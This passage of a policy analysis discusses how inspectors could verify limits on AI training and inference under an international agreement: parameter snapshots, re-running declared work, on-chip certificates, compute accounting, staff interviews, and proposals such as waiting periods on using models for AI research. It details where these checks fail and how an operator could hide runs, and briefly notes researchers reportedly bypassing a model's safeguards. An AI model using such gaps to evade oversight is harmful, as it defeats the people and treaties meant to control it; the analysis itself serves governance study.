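Network taps could provide more evidence of whether chips are serving customers or producing rollouts for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Chips serving customers load a model when the service starts or the company releases a new version, whereas chips producing rollouts regularly receive new parameters, so inspectors could look for repeated deliveries of parameters. Some taps would fit existing equipment, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Developing reliable software to analyse the traffic also remains an open problem.

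### Declaring work and re-running a sample

An operator could instead declare what its chips have been doing and let inspectors test the declaration. Shavit describes how this would work for training:

1. Built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory at random moments. It also records a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes completely if any parameter changes.
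2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the recorded hashes and require a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. On a small cluster that both sides trust, software repeats short segments of the run and compares the results with the next checkpoint. They have to be very close, but tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match.

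The trusted cluster has no outside connection and reports only whether the records are correct and whether the run followed the rules. Inspectors could learn the total compute or the share of RL steps without seeing the developer's data.

RL makes the training transcript harder to verify. Shavit suggests that developers could commit to their training data before a run starts, so that they could not fabricate a history afterwards, but notes that this does not obviously work when the data do not yet exist. In RL, the model generates the data during the run. A developer would have to record the rollouts as they were generated, and inspectors would need to check that the right version of the model produced them and that the weight updates were computed from them.

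Repeating generation exactly is difficult because a small rounding difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem separately and outline ways to control the variation. Prime Intellect had to solve a version of this problem for INTELLECT-2, since contributors could have saved money by running a cheaper model. Contributors returned a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each rollout, and a trusted machine recomputed enough of them to check that the right model had written the text. This is encouraging evidence that people can check rollouts after the fact, although a government trying to hide a training run would be a much stronger opponent than a contributor trying to save money.

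### How many checks inspectors would need

Inspectors need many more random chip inspections to find a small run than a large one. In Shavit's model, the chance that one inspection finds evidence of a prohibited run is:

(k ÷ C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

Here k is the number of chips in the run, C is the number of chips the operator owns, f is the number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit sets f at one snapshot every ten days, which gives each chip in a 30-day run a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one.

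Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and trains at full speed for 30 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 3,900 of the chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips that month for a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of it. A run at MIRI's post-training limit would need only 39 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 6,300 for the same chance. Shavit's calculation also applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation.

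Re-running declared jobs could be cheaper than visiting chips. A facility with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month at half its rated speed, so a run of 10^23 FLOP would take up about 0.8 per cent of that total. If the operator disguised the run with false declarations, inspectors who re-ran about 290 randomly chosen pieces of work of equal size would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one piece of it. These re-runs would use a tiny part of a month's computation, but they help only if a false declaration reliably fails the test. Shavit notes that researchers have already found ways to defeat early versions of such tests.

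### Checking whether the parameters changed

The snapshots Shavit proposes for training could also let inspectors tell rollouts from ordinary inference. Shavit calls inference a particularly straightforward case, because inspectors could save the parameters in a chip's memory and verify them later.

If each chip produced one snapshot every ten days, 1,000 chips would produce about 100 a day. If the chips were serving customers with one approved model, the hashes would keep matching that model for weeks. If they were generating rollouts, the parameters would change at least every few steps, and the snapshots would contain unfamiliar hashes. The developer would then have to produce a transcript showing where the new parameters came from, which would reveal the updates. Inspectors could therefore identify RL without using text or power use to distinguish rollouts from answers to customers.

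The snapshots would have to include everything that affects the model's output. Shavit points out that different programs keep parameters in different parts of memory, and that the chip's software has to find them. If a developer trained only a small set of added parameters and a snapshot missed them, the model would appear unchanged.

Inspectors would also find nothing unusual if an approved model generated training data while its weights stayed the same. This happens in distillation and in forms of RL that generate a large collection of attempts before the first update. The snapshots would match the approved model, and re-running the work would confirm that it took place as declared. To count that inference towards a training limit, inspectors would need to trace the outputs to a later training run, using either the training data or company logs like those Dean and Larsen propose.

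### Certificates produced on the chip

Secure hardware could make these records automatically. The chip would start only with approved software, identify the program and model it was running, and sign a record of both with a secret key stored on the chip. An inspector could check the signature remotely and learn which model had run without receiving a copy of it.

Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip would ultimately give inspectors the clearest view of what the chip is doing. They also list unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including hidden weaknesses built in by a supplier. Insecure chips might have to be replaced. Scher and Thiergart consider a separate secure processor beside each chip, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a faster option. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then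 fit it to chips already in use.

Such hardware could also restrict what a chip runs. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, an international authority approves inference with a particular 70-billion-parameter model on one type of server. If the approval applied to one exact set of parameters, the chips could not generate rollouts from the updated model after the first RL step, because each update changes the parameters. A company would also need new approval whenever it updated the model it offers to the public.

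Baker and colleagues warn against giving one party too much control over hardware that can enforce rules as well as report on them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

None of these records would be enough if the operator could leave some work undeclared. Inspectors would therefore add up the compute used by the verified jobs and compare the total with what the facility could have supplied, a procedure called compute accounting.

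This method must be very precise to rule out small post-training runs. At the facility with 10,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the month's work to rule out a prohibited run of 10^23 FLOP, and about 92 per cent to rule out a new model trained at MIRI's ceiling.

Ordinary technical choices can create much larger gaps. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that officially takes 10^25 FLOP, but in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat some calculations to save memory. The difference is 50 times MIRI's post-training limit. Inspectors would have to know how much repetition the program needed. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible efficiency and power use among the unsolved research problems.

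Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored facilities. They argue that a lower compute threshold does not by itself weaken the controls, because inspectors monitor each chip and can shut down the whole site if they remain uncertain. But a shutdown would also stop service to customers, so they have not shown that states could enforce a low limit while allowing inference to continue.

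### What staff could tell inspectors

Employees often know whether a job is training a model or serving customers, even if the chips don't show it, because somebody has to choose the RL tasks, write the programs that score the attempts and decide what to do with the results. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site, examined company records and questioned employees could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

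Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new chips, so states could use them while engineers developed the other methods. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person conversations because a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own initiative. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple but uncertain, since their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A post-training run that needed only 39 chips for a month could involve far fewer people than pre-training a large model.

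## Whether inference itself should be restricted

If a treaty limited both reinforcement learning and inference for uses such as customer service, inspectors would have much less need to tell them apart. Most of the drafts don't do this because it would restrict AI services that people use harmlessly. But a finished model can do harm, or help to build a better model, without any further training.

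### Why most drafts leave inference free

Scher and colleagues treat continued inference as a reward for joining their agreement, since other states would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. Members could increase the pressure to join by also refusing to rent chips to outsiders over the internet or to let them send requests to AI models. Restricting inference for everyone would weaken the incentive to join.

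Fist and colleagues want American policy to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They also want it to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. A general limit on inference would conflict with both aims.

Restricting particular uses also affects more people than restricting models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, supporters of rules on models argue that such rules put the burden on developers and leave users free to apply the technology as they like. Carnegie sees serious objections to both approaches, but notes that rules on uses are often much more onerous.

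Closer inspection can also expose secrets. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

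Inference poses a similar problem, because an inspector who wants to know how a model is being used may have to read what people ask it. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even to check for prohibited training. The agreement they propose would allow more automated checks at such sites and give foreign inspectors less access. Armies and intelligence agencies would find it much harder to let inspectors read their requests.

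### MIRI's condition

Scher and colleagues give two conditions under which governments would have to control inference as well as training. One is that somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through use alone. The other is that a model can substantially automate AI development, since it could then help find more efficient algorithms to offset the limits on hardware. They add that such controls would be more invasive than the measures in their draft.

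They judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. This addresses only the second condition. They did not make a similar judgement about catastrophic misuse, although their willingness to keep ChatGPT running suggests they thought the risk acceptable.

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. Many AI companies already screen requests for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how complete the screening is or whether it would remain reliable as models improved. If governments waited too long to reach an agreement, verifying that chips were doing only permitted work might become impossible.

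Dangerous answers are hard to find partly because there are so many ordinary ones. Suppose that at the service described earlier, which writes 100 million answers a day, one answer in a million is dangerous. Inspectors reading answers at random would have to read about 2.3 million to have a 90 per cent chance of finding even one. Software could screen every answer, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and find at most 100 dangerous answers.

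The agreement already prohibits one use of finished models, which is to carry out banned research. Article VIII restricts research that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed to reach them. Members would have to stop any entity from doing the research classed as banned, so a company could not avoid the ban by giving the work to a model. MIRI's May 2026 summary accordingly requires facilities to confirm that their chips are not used for prohibited research or training.

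Most of the checks on research in Article IX depend on monitoring the people who do it. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. If models could do much of the research, a secret project would need fewer of these people, and interviews would be less likely to expose it.

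### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that their models were doing a growing share of AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

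In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

The share of research that a model leads is weak evidence of how much the model speeds research up. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but all of them still have to wait for the same experiments, overall progress may hardly change. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

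In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This newer figure is better evidence for MIRI's second condition because it measures speed and comes from an outside organisation, although it covers only one company.

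Faster algorithmic progress would weaken a compute limit sooner. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a post-training run at MIRI's limit would, in about two years, match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. If help from AI doubled that rate, this would take about one year.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without people, but could become able to in the near future, The Straits Times reported. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation of AI research, but are less sure how much automation would accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks would be.

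MIRI's condition requires only substantial automation, and METR's figure is hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes little difference to AI development. The August 2025 judgement therefore can't safely be applied to the leading models of late 2026, although it may still hold for the older models it was about. If states signed the agreement now rather than in August 2025, they would have to decide whether the newer models could stay in service without controls on their use.

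There is less evidence on whether a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that increasingly capable systems were beginning to show abilities that raised concerns about cyber offence and biological misuse. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity. Both warnings are serious, but neither establishes that a current model could cause harm on the scale MIRI has in mind.

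### Four possible rules

Governments could cap the total amount of inference, limit its speed, ban specified uses or only monitor it. Two American proposals illustrate the last two options. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that companies report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research.

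| Rule | Closest texts | What inspectors would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on total inference | None of the drafts, though Al Ramiah and colleagues' chip budgets could work as one | How much each chip computes, and how much of that is inference |
| Speed limit | Aguirre, and possibly *A Narrow Path* | The number of chips and the links between them, or which outputs contributed to others |
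| Ban on specified uses | Amodei's waiting period, and Scher and colleagues' research restrictions | Which model did each job, and what the job was for |
| Monitoring alone | Scher and colleagues for most uses of existing models, and ARI for automated research | Whether chips are training a model, or company figures on automation |

Quotas and speed limits intrude least on users, because inspectors would not have to read anything that people write. But they would do little to stop automated research. Suppose a company ran 1,000 copies of a V3-sized model as researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second nonstop. Together they would need about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the full speed of roughly four H100s. That is less than half a per cent of what the service with 100 million answers a day would use, so a quota low enough to stop the copies would also end almost all of the service.

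Even if the model were larger, with 10^12 active parameters, the same 1,000 copies would need about 100 H100s running at full speed, a thousandth of the computing power Aguirre's speed limit would allow one system.

Some automated research could also take place outside inspected facilities. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave uninspected could run about 430 copies of V3 at 50 tokens a second each, if they had enough memory. The copies would still need other chips for any large experiments, so a limit on training or research compute could slow such a project more than a limit on the tokens its copies generate.

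### Banning a use for a limited time

Amodei proposes legislation, not a treaty, that would target automated research directly. Companies would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance their next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, during which companies could still use the model for safety work. Amodei would also let regulators block a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

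Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the pledge grossly inadequate. For the sake of argument, he assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed the whole sequence by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

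The delay would probably be shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how quickly AI might improve itself. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. These figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but the reason for the short delay would apply at any company that releases new models often.

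Anthropic's pledge also has loopholes. The 14 days begin after training, so it is unclear whether the company could use a checkpoint for research while post-training continued. The pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which might not include a smaller model distilled from the new one. The pledge also binds only Anthropic, so if the company released a model during the wait, another developer could immediately use it for capabilities research.

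Inspectors could enforce a complete ban on internal use by checking which parameters were loaded on the company's own chips, using snapshots like those Shavit proposes for training. The exemption for safety work makes enforcement harder, since inspectors would also have to judge what each job was for. They would face the same disputes as the auditors in Dean and Larsen's scheme.

A government can also restrict who may use a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Rasser (2026) recounts this episode in *America Needs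 an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* and calls for a standing agency that could evaluate such risks and choose a more proportionate remedy.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models. The same order would have had little effect on V3, whose parameters anyone can download. The order also shows that a restriction on some users can cut off all users if the company can't separate the restricted ones from the rest.

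### Monitoring without a limit

War on the Rocks describes early warning as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but one that rivals might accept because both could continue development. The article applies this to large training runs, which governments would declare in advance. The reports that ARI proposes could serve a similar purpose for automated research. Companies would report confidentially to the US government on auditable measures of automation and the state of human oversight, and would have to report any material change within four business days.

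Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on both development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their claim is most plausible for facts a company already records, such as which models are in service and which accounts use them. Inspectors could check these records without reading customers' conversations. The claim is less plausible for a rule that depends on what users intend to do with a model's answers.

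Reports also need to arrive while a government can still act on them. A company that filed only quarterly could train a new model, wait 14 days, and then use it for capabilities research for more than two months before the next report. If finishing a new model counted as a material change, ARI's four-day rule for reporting such changes would give the government at least a week's warning before that research began under Anthropic's current 14-day wait, or about eight weeks under a 60-day wait.
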